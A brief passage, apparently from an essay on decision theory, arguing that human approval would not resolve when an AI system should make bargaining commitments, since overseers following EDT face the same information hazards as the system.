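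Human approval would not settle when to commit either. To judge whether a commitment is wise, the overseers would have to think about the same bargaining problems as the system, and they may learn something about their own position. If they follow EDT and can't bind themselves, they have the same reason as Alice to be careful about what they find out first.
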